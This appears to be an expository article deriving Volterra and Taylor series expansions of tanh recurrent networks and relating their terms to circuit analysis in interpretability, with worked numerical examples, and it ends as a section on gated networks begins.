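# Volterra and Taylor expansions of nonlinear recurrent networks

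## Recurrent networks, paths and circuits

A recurrent neural network is a model for sequences such as text, speech or sensor readings. It takes in one element at a time and updates a vector of numbers, called the hidden state, which carries all the information that passes from one time step to the next. If the output at step 100 depends on the input at step 3, that input's effect has passed through 97 updates of the hidden state. This makes it hard to say which inputs caused a given output, because the effects of different inputs are mixed together in the same coordinates.

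Taylor and Volterra expansions separate those effects by writing the output as a sum of terms, each a coefficient times a product of inputs from one or more earlier steps. A term with one input factor describes the effect of that input by itself, and a term with several factors describes an effect that cannot be split into separate effects of its inputs. If a few terms made up most of the output, they would give a short description of the network's computation, but it is much less clear whether trained networks can be described so briefly.

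### The recurrence and its operating point

The simplest widely used version, the Elman network, has the update

$$h_t = \tanh(W h_{t-1} + U x_t + b).$$

Here $x_t$ is the input vector at step $t$ and $h_t$ is the hidden state, with $n$ entries. The matrix $W$ holds the recurrent weights, $U$ holds the input weights, and $b$ is the bias vector. Training sets all three, and they stay the same at every step. The function tanh acts on each entry separately. It has slope 1 at zero and flattens out towards −1 and 1. The whole update rule is called the recurrence. A linear readout, $y_t = V h_t + c$, turns the state into an output, such as one score per star rating when the task is to classify reviews.

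Some networks use the logistic sigmoid, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, instead of tanh. Since $\tanh(z) = 2\sigma(2z) - 1$, most results for one carry over to the other after a change of weights. One difference that matters later is that, with no bias and no input, a tanh network that starts at zero stays there, while a sigmoid network leaves zero immediately because $\sigma(0) = 1/2$.

A fixed point is a state $h^*$ that the recurrence maps to itself under a constant input $x^*$, so that $h^* = \tanh(W h^* + U x^* + b)$. Any expansion needs an operating point, a state and an input from which to measure deviations. A fixed point is the convenient choice because the state stays there until the input changes. In a trained network, one has to search for fixed points numerically. *The geometry of integration in text classification RNNs* (2020) started from states that the network had visited on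 test examples, added noise, and minimised how far one update with zero input moves the state. It also counted approximate fixed points, which is common practice.

Near the operating point, the first derivatives of the update describe what small deviations do. These derivatives form two matrices, the recurrent Jacobian (with respect to the state) and the input Jacobian. The slope of tanh is $1 - \tanh^2$, so for this recurrence

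$$J_{\text{rec}} = D W, \qquad J_{\text{inp}} = D U, \qquad D = \mathrm{diag}\big(1 - (h^*_i)^2\big),$$

and to first order

$$h_t - h^* \approx J_{\text{rec}}\,(h_{t-1} - h^*) + J_{\text{inp}}\,(x_t - x^*).$$

The matrix $D$ determines how much of a small change each unit passes on. A unit resting at 0 passes on all of it, a unit at 0.9 passes on 19%, and a unit at 0.99 about 2%. Both Jacobians therefore change with the operating point, as *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics* (2019) stresses, and each expansion point gives a different linear approximation of the network.

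*Reverse engineering recurrent neural networks with Jacobian switching linear dynamical systems* (2021) supports linearizing around fixed points by citing the Hartman–Grobman theorem, by which a nonlinear system near a hyperbolic fixed point behaves qualitatively like its linearization. For a discrete update, a fixed point is hyperbolic if no eigenvalue of the Jacobian there has magnitude exactly one. Networks with a long memory may not meet this condition. The sentiment classifiers in the 2019 work, for example, store accumulated evidence along a line of marginally stable points, which the theorem does not cover.

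### One path per input

Take the operating point at zero, with zero bias. Then $D$ is the identity, and for small states the recurrence reduces to $h_t = W h_{t-1} + U x_t$. Starting from $h_0 = 0$ and substituting each line into the next gives

$$h_1 = U x_1$$
$$h_2 = U x_2 + W U x_1$$
$$h_3 = U x_3 + W U x_2 + W^2 U x_1$$

and in general, with $k$ for the lag between an input and the present,

$$h_t = \sum_{k=0}^{t-1} W^k U x_{t-k}, \qquad y_t = c + \sum_{k=0}^{t-1} V W^k U x_{t-k}.$$

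Each term is a path, a chain of matrices that carries the input from one time step to the output. There is one path for each input so far. The matrix $V W^k U$ has one row per output and one column per input coordinate, and we can compute it from the weights without running the network. We can interpret each path separately because its contribution doesn't depend on the other inputs. For example, replacing $x_3$ with zero in a sequence of 100 inputs changes the final output by exactly $-V W^{97} U x_3$, whatever the other 99 inputs are.

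The same sum holds approximately around another fixed point, with $J_{\text{rec}}$ and $J_{\text{inp}}$ in place of $W$ and $U$. *The geometry of integration in text classification RNNs* splits the matrix power in this sum along the eigenvectors of $J_{\text{rec}}$. Along an eigenvector with eigenvalue $\lambda$, the effect of an input shrinks by a factor of $|\lambda|$ at each step. The network's memory in that direction therefore has a time constant of $1/|\log|\lambda||$ steps, which is about 9.5 steps for an eigenvalue of 0.9 and about 99.5 for 0.99.

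Purely linear recurrent networks predict text poorly. In *Input Switched Affine Networks*, Foerster, Gilmer and colleagues (2016) trained several kinds of recurrent network to predict the next character of Wikipedia text. A fully linear network had a loss of 3.1 bits per character (lower is better), and making it bigger did not help. This was only slightly better than the 3.3 bits of a naive Bayes model, which treats every earlier character as a separate piece of evidence. Adding a nonlinear readout to the linear network reduced the loss to 2.15, and ordinary nonlinear recurrent networks with about 1.3 million parameters reached 1.59. The linearization of a trained network around a single operating point is also a linear recurrence, so it presumably could not do much better on this task than the linear networks trained directly. A large part of the computation must therefore depend on the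 terms that linearization discards.

### What circuit analysis wants from such a sum

The term circuit comes from work on image classifiers. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, used it for a subgraph of a network consisting of features, which are directions in activation space, and the weighted connections between them. Later definitions tie the subgraph to a behaviour, but differ in strictness. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) requires that the circuit on its own fully recreate the model's input–output behaviour. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) defines a circuit as the smallest subgraph that is faithful to the model's behaviour on a task, where faithfulness is a matter of degree. Researchers test this by keeping the circuit intact, replacing all other activations with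 those from a corrupted input, and checking whether the behaviour remains. Faithfulness typically rises quickly as the circuit grows, but reaches its maximum only after many minor connections are added. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) also scores circuits on prompts that were not used to select them. These definitions share the idea of a small set of components and connections that accounts for a behaviour and predicts the effect of interventions.

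By that standard the linear path sum is close to ideal. Its terms are the candidate components, an analyst can rank them by size, and the effect of deleting one is known in advance. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, got a sum of this kind out of a transformer, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer handles all positions of a text in parallel, and components known as attention heads move information from earlier positions to later ones. For a model with one layer of heads and nothing else, the output scores (logits) are

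$$\Big(\mathrm{Id} \otimes W_U W_E + \sum_{h} A^h \otimes W_U W^h_{OV} W_E\Big)\, x.$$

The matrix $W_E$ turns tokens into vectors, $W_U$ turns vectors into scores for the next token, and $W^h_{OV}$ is the operation that head $h$ applies to each vector it moves. The attention pattern $A^h$ contains the weights each position gives to earlier ones, and $\otimes$ pairs the movement between positions with the operation on each vector. Elhage and colleagues obtained the formula by writing the model as a product with one factor per layer and multiplying it out. Each term is a path from input tokens to output scores, and they say each path "can be reasoned about independently".

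The remaining obstacle is that $A^h$ itself depends on the tokens. To remove this dependence, they run the model once to record the attention patterns, then run it again with those patterns frozen. In the second run the logits are a linear function of the tokens, as in the linear recurrence.

With two layers, the product also yields paths through two heads in succession. Two layers of twelve heads, for example, give one direct path, 24 paths through a single head and 144 through a pair. Elhage and colleagues ran a two-layer model repeatedly with frozen attention patterns, capped the number of heads that a path could pass through, and compared the losses. Paths through two heads had little effect on the loss, so they studied the shorter paths instead. A similar result would be useful for a recurrent network, because its long sum could then be truncated with little harm.

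However, freezing the attention patterns leaves unexplained how the model arrived at them. The most interesting mechanism in that two-layer model is the induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies whatever followed it. It works because one head changes where another attends, and that step happens inside the frozen part. A separated path can also be large. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, the matrix for a single head has about 2.5 billion entries.

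Transformers also have a structural advantage over tanh networks. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, writes the residual stream, the vector that runs through a transformer's layers, as the sum of the input embedding and the outputs of all the components so far. Each output may be a complicated nonlinear function of what came before, but the outputs are added together, apart from a rescaling step that analysts can mostly absorb into the weights. A tanh recurrence instead puts its entire state through a nonlinearity at every step. Transformers do have nonlinear blocks between the attention layers, and Elhage and colleagues concede that they cannot linearize through these blocks as they did with attention.

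*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) notes that the relevant mechanism in recurrent computation may be a trajectory through state space, as the fixed-point literature describes it, rather than a subgraph. The subgraph and trajectory descriptions are compatible, but a trajectory does not by itself show which parts of the output come from which inputs.

### Why tanh breaks the sum

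Take a network with a single unit, and let $p$ be what the previous state contributes inside the tanh and $q$ what the current input contributes. The new state is $\tanh(p+q)$. The addition formula for tanh gives the exact gap between this and the sum of the separate effects:

$$\tanh(p+q) = \tanh p + \tanh q - \tanh p \,\tanh q \,\tanh(p+q).$$

The last term contains both contributions and belongs to neither.

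| $p$ | $q$ | $\tanh p + \tanh q$ | $\tanh(p+q)$ | gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.199 | 0.197 | −0.002 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.523 | 0.964 | −0.559 |
| 2 | −1 | 0.202 | 0.762 | +0.559 |

When the contributions are small, the gap is about 1% of the sum, so a linear approximation is adequate. When the contributions are of size 1, their separate effects add up to 1.523, which is outside the range of tanh.

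In a recurrent network, the loss of additivity carries forward to later steps. With all weights set to 1 and the bias set to 0, the second state is $h_2 = \tanh(\tanh(x_1) + x_2)$. The effect of $x_1 = 1$ on $h_2$, measured relative to $x_1 = 0$, is 0.642 when $x_2 = 0$, 0.181 when $x_2 = 1$, and 0.528 when $x_2 = -1$. In the linear network it would be 1 in all three cases. At step 3, $h_2$ enters the next tanh as a single number, such as 0.943 when both inputs are 1, and that number doesn't identify separate contributions from $x_1$ and $x_2$.

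One can divide $\tanh(p+q)$ between $p$ and $q$ by convention. Murdoch, Liu and Yu (2018), in *Beyond Word Importance*, needed such a rule for LSTMs, a kind of recurrent network with gates. If the contributions are added one at a time and each is credited with the change it makes, the shares sum to the right total but depend on the order. With $p = q = 1$, whichever comes first gets 0.762 and the other gets 0.202. Murdoch and colleagues average over all orders, so each gets 0.482. The rule is useful in practice: in the phrase "used to be my favorite", their method, which builds on it, scored "my favorite" as strongly positive and "used to be" as strongly negative, while the four methods they compared it with rated "favorite" as neutral or negative. But $p$'s share still depends on $q$ (it would be 0.762 if $q$ were 0), so unlike a path in the linear sum, it cannot be used to predict what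 $p$ will contribute in a different context.

Another option is to change the network. The main model of Foerster and colleagues has no tanh. Each input character selects its own weight matrix and bias, and the state splits exactly into one contribution per earlier character. The model matched the nonlinear networks at the largest size, with a loss of 1.58 bits, but did worse than them at the smallest. This approach does not help explain a tanh network that has already been trained.

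For such a network the proposal is to stop forcing the gap onto individual inputs and to give it terms of its own. Near zero,

$$\tanh z = z - \frac{z^3}{3} + \frac{2z^5}{15} - \dots$$

Substituting $z = p + q$ into the cubic term gives $-p^3/3$ and $-q^3/3$, which each depend on one contribution, and the interaction terms $-p^2 q - p q^2$. At $p = q = 0.1$, the interaction terms sum to −0.002, which matches the gap in the table. At $p = q = 1$, they sum to −2, but the true gap is −0.559, so truncating the series at the cubic term can be less accurate than making no correction.

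In the recurrence, $p$ is itself a function of earlier inputs, so substituting the series into itself at each step produces a power series in all the inputs so far, called a Volterra series. In *Implicit N-grams Induced by Recurrence*, Sun and Lu (2022) assumed that the hidden state is small and expanded the update to first order in the previous state, leaving its dependence on the current word exact. This gave one term for each run of consecutive words ending at the current one. The full series keeps products of every order, and its value as a circuit depends on how many terms it has for a sequence of a given length and how few of them are enough to reproduce the trained network's behavior.

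## Deriving the series for a tanh recurrence

When the input and the output are single numbers at each step, the Volterra series of a system has the form

$$y_t = g_0 + \sum_{k} g_1(k)\,x_{t-k} + \sum_{k_1,k_2} g_2(k_1,k_2)\,x_{t-k_1}x_{t-k_2} + \sum_{k_1,k_2,k_3} g_3(k_1,k_2,k_3)\,x_{t-k_1}x_{t-k_2}x_{t-k_3} + \dots$$

Each lag runs from 0, the current step, back to the first input. The Volterra kernel of order $n$, $g_n$, takes $n$ lags and returns the coefficient of the product of the inputs at those lags. For a linear recurrence with one unit and readout weight $v$, the only kernel besides the constant is $g_1(k) = v w^k u$, the coefficient of a single path. If the output depends only on the last $L$ inputs, $g_n$ is an array with $n$ dimensions and $L$ entries along each, as Usevich, Dreesen and Ishteva (2021) note in *Low-rank tensor recovery for Jacobian-based Volterra identification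 of parallel Wiener-Hammerstein systems*. With vector inputs, each input in the product also needs an index for its coordinate.

The entries $g_2(0,1)$ and $g_2(1,0)$ multiply the same product, so only their sum affects the output. The usual convention gives both the same value, which makes the kernel symmetric. *Analytical Foundations of Volterra Series* (Boyd, Chua and Desoer, 1984) proves that two Volterra series describe the same input–output map exactly when their symmetric kernels agree at every order. In the third-order sum, a product such as $x_t^2 x_{t-1}$ occurs three times and a product of inputs from three different steps occurs six times, so their coefficients must be divided by three and six to give the kernel entries.

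### Relation to the Taylor series

If a system has no memory, then $y_t = f(x_t)$, and the Taylor series of $f$ has one coefficient per order. The cubic coefficient, for example, multiplies only $x_t^3$. This series is a Volterra series in which every kernel is zero unless all its lags are zero. If the system has memory, the second-order terms include $x_t^2$, $x_t x_{t-1}$, $x_{t-1}^2$, $x_t x_{t-2}$ and so on, each with its own coefficient, so the coefficients at each order form a function of the lags.

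After $t$ steps from a given starting state, a recurrent network's output is an ordinary function of $t$ inputs, and its Volterra series is the multivariate Taylor series of that function. Each entry of the symmetric kernel $g_n$ is an $n$-th partial derivative at the operating point, divided by $n!$.

The Volterra form requires that each coefficient depend on the lags and not on $t$. This holds if the network starts at a fixed point, because resting there for extra steps before the first input changes nothing. A network that starts elsewhere has different coefficients at each step until the effect of its starting state dies out. For inputs that reach infinitely far into the past, Grigoryeva and Ortega (2019) show in *Differentiable reservoir computing* that an analytic system has a Volterra series with time-independent coefficients if it also has fading memory, meaning that inputs far enough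 in the past have a vanishing effect on the present output.

### From Volterra to recurrent networks

The mathematician Vito Volterra studied expansions of this kind from the 1880s, for inputs that vary continuously in time. *Functional Expansions* (2022) describes his idea as sampling the input at $N$ moments, expanding the output as an ordinary function of the $N$ values, and letting $N$ go to infinity, so that the sums become integrals. A recurrent network receives its input in discrete steps, so its expansion doesn't need the limit.

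Engineering use of the series began with Norbert Wiener. According to George's *Continuous Nonlinear Systems* (1959), he first applied it to a nonlinear circuit in 1942, to compute the average behaviour of a detector circuit with a random input. He later developed an orthogonal version for random inputs, which matters for fitting. In the late 1950s, George and others at MIT worked out how to derive the kernels of a combined system from those of its parts. Rugh's *Nonlinear system theory* (1981) covers the Volterra and Wiener approach at book length. Boyd and colleagues judged that none of the MIT work was rigorous and set out to supply the missing analysis, which they found relatively easy.

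Grigoryeva and Ortega later treated recurrent networks as one case of a general state-space system. *Understanding Recurrent Neural Networks Using Nonequilibrium Response Theory* (2020) derived a Volterra series for networks with noise in the hidden state. The series describes the expected output and holds for sufficiently small inputs.

### Matching powers of the input scale

Take the tanh recurrence with zero bias and $h_0 = 0$. Multiply every input by a small number $\varepsilon$ and write the resulting state as a power series in $\varepsilon$:

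$$h_t(\varepsilon) = \varepsilon h^{(1)}_t + \varepsilon^2 h^{(2)}_t + \varepsilon^3 h^{(3)}_t + \dots$$

In $h^{(n)}_t$, the subscript is the time step and the superscript is the order. A product of $n$ inputs has a factor of $\varepsilon^n$, so $h^{(n)}_t$ contains exactly the terms with $n$ input factors. George uses this scaling to define the order of a system. We use $\varepsilon$ only to keep track of the orders, and we set it to 1 at the end.

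Inside the tanh at step $t$ stands

$$z_t = \varepsilon\big(W h^{(1)}_{t-1} + U x_t\big) + \varepsilon^2 W h^{(2)}_{t-1} + \varepsilon^3 W h^{(3)}_{t-1} + \dots$$

Now substitute this into $\tanh z = z - z^3/3 + 2z^5/15 - \dots$ and compare the two expressions for $h_t(\varepsilon)$. Two power series that agree for all small $\varepsilon$ have the same coefficients, so the powers must match one by one. The first power gives

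$$h^{(1)}_t = W h^{(1)}_{t-1} + U x_t,$$

which is the linear network. The second gives $h^{(2)}_t = W h^{(2)}_{t-1}$. Nothing feeds this equation and it starts at zero, so $h^{(2)}_t$ is zero at every step. All other even orders vanish too, because tanh is an odd function: reversing the sign of every input reverses the sign of the state, and a product of an even number of inputs would not change sign.

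At the third power, the cubic term of tanh contributes for the first time. The bracket that it cubes is $W h^{(1)}_{t-1} + U x_t$, which is $h^{(1)}_t$ itself. Hence

$$h^{(3)}_t = W h^{(3)}_{t-1} - \tfrac13 \big(h^{(1)}_t\big)^3,$$

with the cube taken separately for each entry of the vector. The fifth order is easiest to see for a single unit, with weights $w$ and $u$:

$$h^{(5)}_t = w h^{(5)}_{t-1} - \big(h^{(1)}_t\big)^2\, w h^{(3)}_{t-1} + \tfrac{2}{15}\big(h^{(1)}_t\big)^5.$$

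The middle term comes from expanding $(\varepsilon a + \varepsilon^3 b)^3$, where the $\varepsilon^5$ term is $3\varepsilon^5 a^2 b$. The 3 cancels the $1/3$ in front of the cube. Here $a$ is $h^{(1)}_t$ and $b$ is $w h^{(3)}_{t-1}$, the third-order signal arriving from the previous step, before the current step adds its own cubic correction.

Every order therefore obeys a linear recurrence with the same matrix $W$. Products appear only in the terms that drive it, which contain lower orders we have already computed. *Structured interpolation for multivariate transfer functions of quadratic-bilinear systems* (Benner, Gugercin and Werner, 2023) applies the same procedure to differential equations with quadratic terms and describes the result as a cascade of linear subsystems. George had already solved a feedback loop with a cubic element this way. The even orders he computed also vanish, and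 the fifth order again comes from the square of a first-order signal multiplied by the third-order one.

The matching also shows how the error of a truncated series depends on the size of the inputs. *Input-tailored system-theoretic model order reduction for quadratic-bilinear systems* (2018) proves, for differential equations whose starting state varies with the scale $\varepsilon$, that the remainder after $N$ orders shrinks at least as fast as $\varepsilon^{N+1}$ over a fixed time interval. The same holds for the tanh recurrence over a fixed number of steps. Because its fourth-order term is zero, stopping after order three leaves an error that shrinks like $\varepsilon^5$, so halving small enough inputs reduces the error by a factor of about 32. This result does not determine how small the inputs must be for the full series to converge.

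### The third-order kernel

For one unit, the first-order part is $h^{(1)}_t = \sum_k w^k u\, x_{t-k}$. Unrolling the third-order recurrence gives

$$h^{(3)}_t = -\frac13 \sum_{j \ge 0} w^j \big(h^{(1)}_{t-j}\big)^3.$$

The index $j$ counts how many steps ago the cubing happened. An input with lag $k$ had by then travelled $k-j$ steps, and so it enters the cube with weight $w^{k-j}u$. It can enter only if it had already arrived, which means that $j$ is at most the smallest of the three lags. Multiplying the three weights together and adding up the possible values of $j$ gives the kernel of the state:

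$$g_3(k_1,k_2,k_3) = -\frac{u^3}{3}\, w^{k_1+k_2+k_3} \sum_{j=0}^{m} w^{-2j}, \qquad m = \min(k_1,k_2,k_3).$$

A linear readout multiplies this by $v$.

The factor $w^{-2j}$ arises because three signals combine into one. Before they meet, each is multiplied by $w$ at every step, so their product is multiplied by $w^3$. After they meet, the single remaining signal is multiplied by $w$ at every step. Each step after the meeting therefore contributes $w$ instead of $w^3$, which is a relative factor of $w^{-2}$. If $|w|$ is below 1, the largest contribution comes from the earliest possible meeting, at the step when the latest of the three inputs arrives.

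This has a consequence for memory. Summing the geometric series turns the kernel into

$$g_3 = -\frac{u^3}{3}\, w^{k_1+k_2+k_3-2m}\,\frac{1-w^{2m+2}}{1-w^2}.$$

When all three lags equal $k$, the power of $w$ is $k$, the same as in the first-order kernel, so the cubic effect of one old input fades at about the same rate as its linear effect. With $w = 0.5$ and $u = 1$, the cubic coefficient at lag 5 is −0.0139 and the linear coefficient is 0.0313. An interaction between the current input and two inputs from $k$ steps ago fades much faster, as $w^{2k}$. At $k=5$ its kernel entry is about −0.0003.

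With many hidden units, the powers of $w$ become matrices and the three signals can meet at any unit. The contribution of inputs at lags $k_1,k_2,k_3$ that meet at unit $i$, $j$ steps ago, is

$$-\frac13\,\big(V W^j\big)_{\cdot i}\;\prod_{r=1}^{3}\big(W^{k_r-j}\,U x_{t-k_r}\big)_i.$$

Three paths lead from inputs to unit $i$, which multiplies their signals, and one path leads from the unit to the output. We can call this a tree term because its branches join. At order five, a tree can join five branches at one unit, or join three first and combine the result with two more later. The number of such trees makes long sequences difficult.

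Either kernel entries or tree terms could be treated as the parts of a circuit. The uniqueness result of Boyd and colleagues implies that the kernels depend only on the input–output map, so two networks with different weights but identical behaviour have identical kernels. A kernel entry adds up all the trees that multiply the same inputs, whichever units they pass through. Large trees that meet at different units may even cancel. Usevich and colleagues complain that a Volterra model doesn't give an intuitive understanding of how a system works internally, and this seems right for kernels estimated from data. When the weights are known, the derivation supplies the missing detail, but it produces many more terms.

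### A two-step example

Let $w = 0.5$ and $u = 1$, and let both inputs be 0.4. The exact states are $h_1 = \tanh(0.4) = 0.3799$ and $h_2 = \tanh(0.5 \times 0.3799 + 0.4) = 0.5299$.

For the series, the first-order state is 0.4 after the first step and $0.5 \times 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.6$ after the second. The third-order part is $-0.4^3/3 = -0.0213$ after the first step and $0.5 \times (-0.0213) - 0.6^3/3 = -0.0827$ after the second. The fifth-order part is $\tfrac{2}{15} \times 0.4^5 = 0.0014$ after the first step. After the second step it is the sum of three terms, $0.0007 + 0.0038 + 0.0104 = 0.0149$.

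| Orders kept | Approximate $h_2$ | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6000 | +0.0701 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.5173 | −0.0125 |
| 1, 3 and 5 | 0.5322 | +0.0023 |
| 1, 3, 5 and 7 | 0.5294 | −0.0004 |

Each extra order reduces the error by a factor of roughly five, and the error alternates in sign because each correction overshoots slightly. The error shrinks this way only when the inputs are small. If both inputs are 1, the true state is 0.881, but the sums up to orders one, three and five are 1.500, 0.208 and 1.663, so adding orders does not improve the approximation.

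The third-order part at step 2 is $-\tfrac13\big[w x_1^3 + (w x_1 + x_2)^3\big]$. Multiplying out the cube splits it into four terms:

| Term | Coefficient | Value at $x_1 = x_2 = 0.4$ |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1^3$ | $-(w + w^3)/3 = -0.2083$ | −0.0133 |
| $x_1^2 x_2$ | $-w^2 = -0.25$ | −0.0160 |
| $x_1 x_2^2$ | $-w = -0.5$ | −0.0320 |
| $x_2^3$ | $-1/3$ | −0.0213 |

The $x_2^3$ term comes from the flattening of tanh applied to $x_2$. The input $x_1$ passes through tanh twice, so its cubic term has two parts. The larger part arises at step 1 and is halved on the way to step 2, leaving −0.0107. The smaller part, −0.0027, arises at step 2, where the input from $x_1$ has already been halved.

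The mixed terms describe how each input reduces the network's sensitivity to the other. Near zero, the slope of tanh is about $1 - z^2$. An input $x_2 = 0.4$ therefore lowers the slope by 0.16. This reduces the linear contribution of $x_1$, which is 0.2, by 16%, giving the $x_1 x_2^2$ term a size of 0.032. Likewise, the 0.2 from $x_1$ lowers the slope by 0.04, which reduces the 0.4 from $x_2$ by 4%, or 0.016. The two interaction terms make up 58% of the third-order correction.

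The $x_1 x_2^2$ term doesn't depend on the sign of $x_2$, so it is still −0.032 when $x_2 = -0.4$. The $x_1^2 x_2$ and $x_2^3$ terms become positive, however, and the four terms add up to only −0.008. The third-order approximation is then −0.208, and the true state is −0.207. A small total correction can therefore come from larger terms that cancel, which matters when dropping terms by size.

We can also use the terms to predict the effect of an intervention. Setting $x_1$ to zero lowers the true $h_2$ by 0.150. The linear term alone predicts a drop of 0.200, because it leaves out the saturation. Adding the three third-order terms that contain $x_1$ changes the predicted drop to 0.139. In the linear network, one coefficient was enough to predict the effect of this deletion in every context. Here the prediction also depends on the value of $x_2$, and the interaction terms show exactly how.

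### Operating points away from zero

Trained networks have biases, and their units seldom rest at zero. Suppose that a unit rests with a constant value $c$ inside its tanh, and let $T = \tanh(c)$ be its resting state. Differentiating the slope $1 - T^2$ repeatedly gives the higher derivatives as polynomials in $T$, and dividing by the factorials gives

$$\tanh(c+\delta) = T + (1-T^2)\,\delta - T(1-T^2)\,\delta^2 - \tfrac13(1-T^2)(1-3T^2)\,\delta^3 + \dots$$

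*Gradient Descent in Neural Networks as Sequential Learning in RKBS* (2023) gives a formula for the coefficient of any order at any $c$. The simplified version for $c = 0$ has an indexing error: it assigns the coefficient of $\delta^{2m-1}$ to $\delta^m$. The even coefficients should vanish at $c = 0$, as they do in the general formula.

The expression has a quadratic term whenever $T$ is not zero. If the deviation is the sum of two contributions, $\delta = p + q$, this term contains the pairwise interaction $-2T(1-T^2)\,pq$, which is absent at the zero operating point. Treating the bias as a constant extra input shows where this interaction comes from. The cubic term in the expansion around zero, $-(c+p+q)^3/3$, contains the three-way product $-2cpq$. Because $c$ is constant, this is a product of two inputs with coefficient $-2c$, which is close to $-2T(1-T^2)$ for small $c$.

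For a unit resting at $T = 0.5$, two contributions of 0.1 together raise the state by 0.1347, while their separate effects add up to 0.1424. The gap of −0.0077 is almost four times the gap for the same contributions at a resting state of zero, and the quadratic term accounts for −0.0075 of it. With contributions of 0.1 and −0.1, the gap is +0.0075, but at a resting state of zero it would be exactly 0. A series for a network with biases therefore needs second-order terms, which will often be the largest correction to the linear part.

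| Resting state $T$ | Slope | Quadratic coefficient | Cubic coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | −0.333 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | −0.375 | −0.063 |
| 0.9 | 0.19 | −0.171 | +0.091 |
| 0.99 | 0.020 | −0.020 | +0.013 |

Every coefficient contains the factor $1-T^2$, so all of them go to zero as the unit saturates. The quadratic coefficient, however, grows in magnitude until $T = 1/\sqrt3 \approx 0.58$ before it shrinks, and the cubic coefficient changes sign at the same point.

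Saturation also does not make a unit more linear. Relative to the slope, the quadratic coefficient is $-T$, which approaches −1, and the cubic one approaches +2/3. Close to saturation, the response to a deviation is roughly the slope times $(1 - e^{-2\delta})/2$, so a push towards zero has a much larger effect than an equal push further into saturation. A saturated unit contributes little for small deviations, but a large enough push can move it out of saturation, and a few low-order terms will describe that badly.

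For the whole network, let $h^*$ be a fixed point under the constant input $x^*$, let $d_t$ be the deviation of the state from $h^*$, and let $\xi_t$ be the deviation of the input from $x^*$. Write $a_t = W d^{(1)}_{t-1} + U\xi_t$ for the first-order deviation inside the tanh. With $T = h^*$, $D = \mathrm{diag}(1-T^2)$ and all products taken entry by entry, matching powers as before gives

$$d^{(1)}_t = D\,a_t, \qquad d^{(2)}_t = D W d^{(2)}_{t-1} - T(1-T^2)\,a_t^2,$$

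$$d^{(3)}_t = D W d^{(3)}_{t-1} - 2T(1-T^2)\,a_t \big(W d^{(2)}_{t-1}\big) - \tfrac13(1-T^2)(1-3T^2)\,a_t^3.$$

The recurrent Jacobian $DW$ replaces $W$ along every path, so saturated units weaken both the paths through them and the interactions that arise in them. Multiplying out $a_t^2$ gives products of two state entries, of a state entry and the current input, and of two current inputs. The second subsystem of Benner and colleagues has the first two kinds, and there too, two first-order signals combine to feed the second order.

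Three-way interactions enter the third-order equation in two ways. The cubic term multiplies three first-order signals at one step, while the quadratic term can multiply two signals at one step and their product by a third signal later. At the zero operating point the quadratic term vanishes, so only the cubic term contributes. Moving away from zero therefore adds trees at both order two and order three, and in the added third-order trees the two multiplications can occur in different units. The logistic sigmoid gives similar equations with different coefficients, and networks that use it for gates contain additional products.

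### Local and global truncation

There are two ways to cut this infinite series short, and they give different approximations. Global truncation unrolls the whole sequence and keeps every term up to a fixed order in the inputs. The sums in the two-step example are global truncations. Local truncation replaces tanh by a polynomial of fixed degree and then runs the resulting network as it is. At degree three and zero bias, the local version is

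$$h_t = z_t - \tfrac13 z_t^3, \qquad z_t = W h_{t-1} + U x_t.$$

On the two-step example, this update gives $h_1 = 0.3787$ and $h_2 = 0.5211$. The global truncation at order three gave $h_2 = 0.5173$, and the exact value is 0.5299. The two approximations agree on all terms up to order three, but the cubic update at step 2 acts on a state that already contains a cubic term, which creates products of five, seven and nine inputs. These extra terms account for the difference of 0.0038 between the approximations.

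The extra terms are incomplete, however. The full fifth-order part of $h_2$ is 0.0149, and the local truncation includes only the 0.0038 that comes from applying the cubic term twice. The other 0.0111 comes from the fifth-degree term of tanh, which the local polynomial lacks. The partial correction brings the result closer to the true value in this example, but it may not in general. Multiplying out a locally truncated network therefore does not give the original network's fifth-order coefficients.

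The degree of the local version also triples with every step, so after 10 steps it is a polynomial of degree $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ in the inputs. Running it still takes little compute, since each step needs only one matrix update and a cube, but its expansion is no longer a short list of terms. At zero bias, a global truncation at order three contains only products of one or three inputs, however long the sequence is. It also takes little compute to run, because one can carry $h^{(1)}$ and $h^{(3)}$ forward together without writing out any individual product.

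Local and global truncations also fail in different ways. The polynomial $z - z^3/3$ follows tanh closely near zero, rises to 2/3 at $z = 1$, and then falls. At $z = 3$ it equals −6, while tanh is almost 1. In a local truncation, the next step uses this wrong value as its state, so one large input can corrupt all later states. In a global truncation, errors in the higher orders never affect the lower ones, and with bounded inputs each order stays bounded as long as the linearized network is stable. If the linearized network is unstable, $h^{(1)}$ can grow without limit even though tanh keeps the true state between −1 and 1.

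In 1959, George drew a related distinction for feedback systems between a series ordered by powers of the input and an iteration series. The iteration series starts with a rough estimate of the output and repeatedly feeds it back through the loop. If the loop contains a delay, the iteration follows the system's own sequence of operations and is exact after finitely many rounds. A recurrent network has a delay of one step, so unrolling it for $t$ steps is an iteration of this kind. Local truncation keeps that sequence of operations and simplifies each one, while global truncation reorders the result by the number of inputs.

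Some approximations truncate only part of the update. Sun and Lu, for example, linearize it only in the previous state. Each of their terms depends on its words in a fully nonlinear way, so it is not a Volterra term. This avoids the poor behaviour of polynomials for large inputs, but it omits every product of two parts of the previous state. The global truncation shows more directly how specific earlier inputs interact, because each of its terms is a product of particular inputs with the same coefficient as in the exact series.

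## Gates and other products of state and input

In the tanh recurrence, inputs interact only because tanh is nonlinear. Gated networks also multiply signals directly. A gate is a vector of numbers between 0 and 1, computed from the previous state and the current input, that multiplies another vector entry by entry. These multiplications produce second-order terms even at zero bias, where the tanh series has none.

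Most recurrent networks used in practice have gates. *Learning Phrase Representations using RNN Encoder-Decoder for Statistical Machine Translation* (2014), which introduced one of the two standard designs, reports that tanh units without gates gave no meaningful result on its task.

### The series for a gate

Gates use the logistic sigmoid, whose series around zero is

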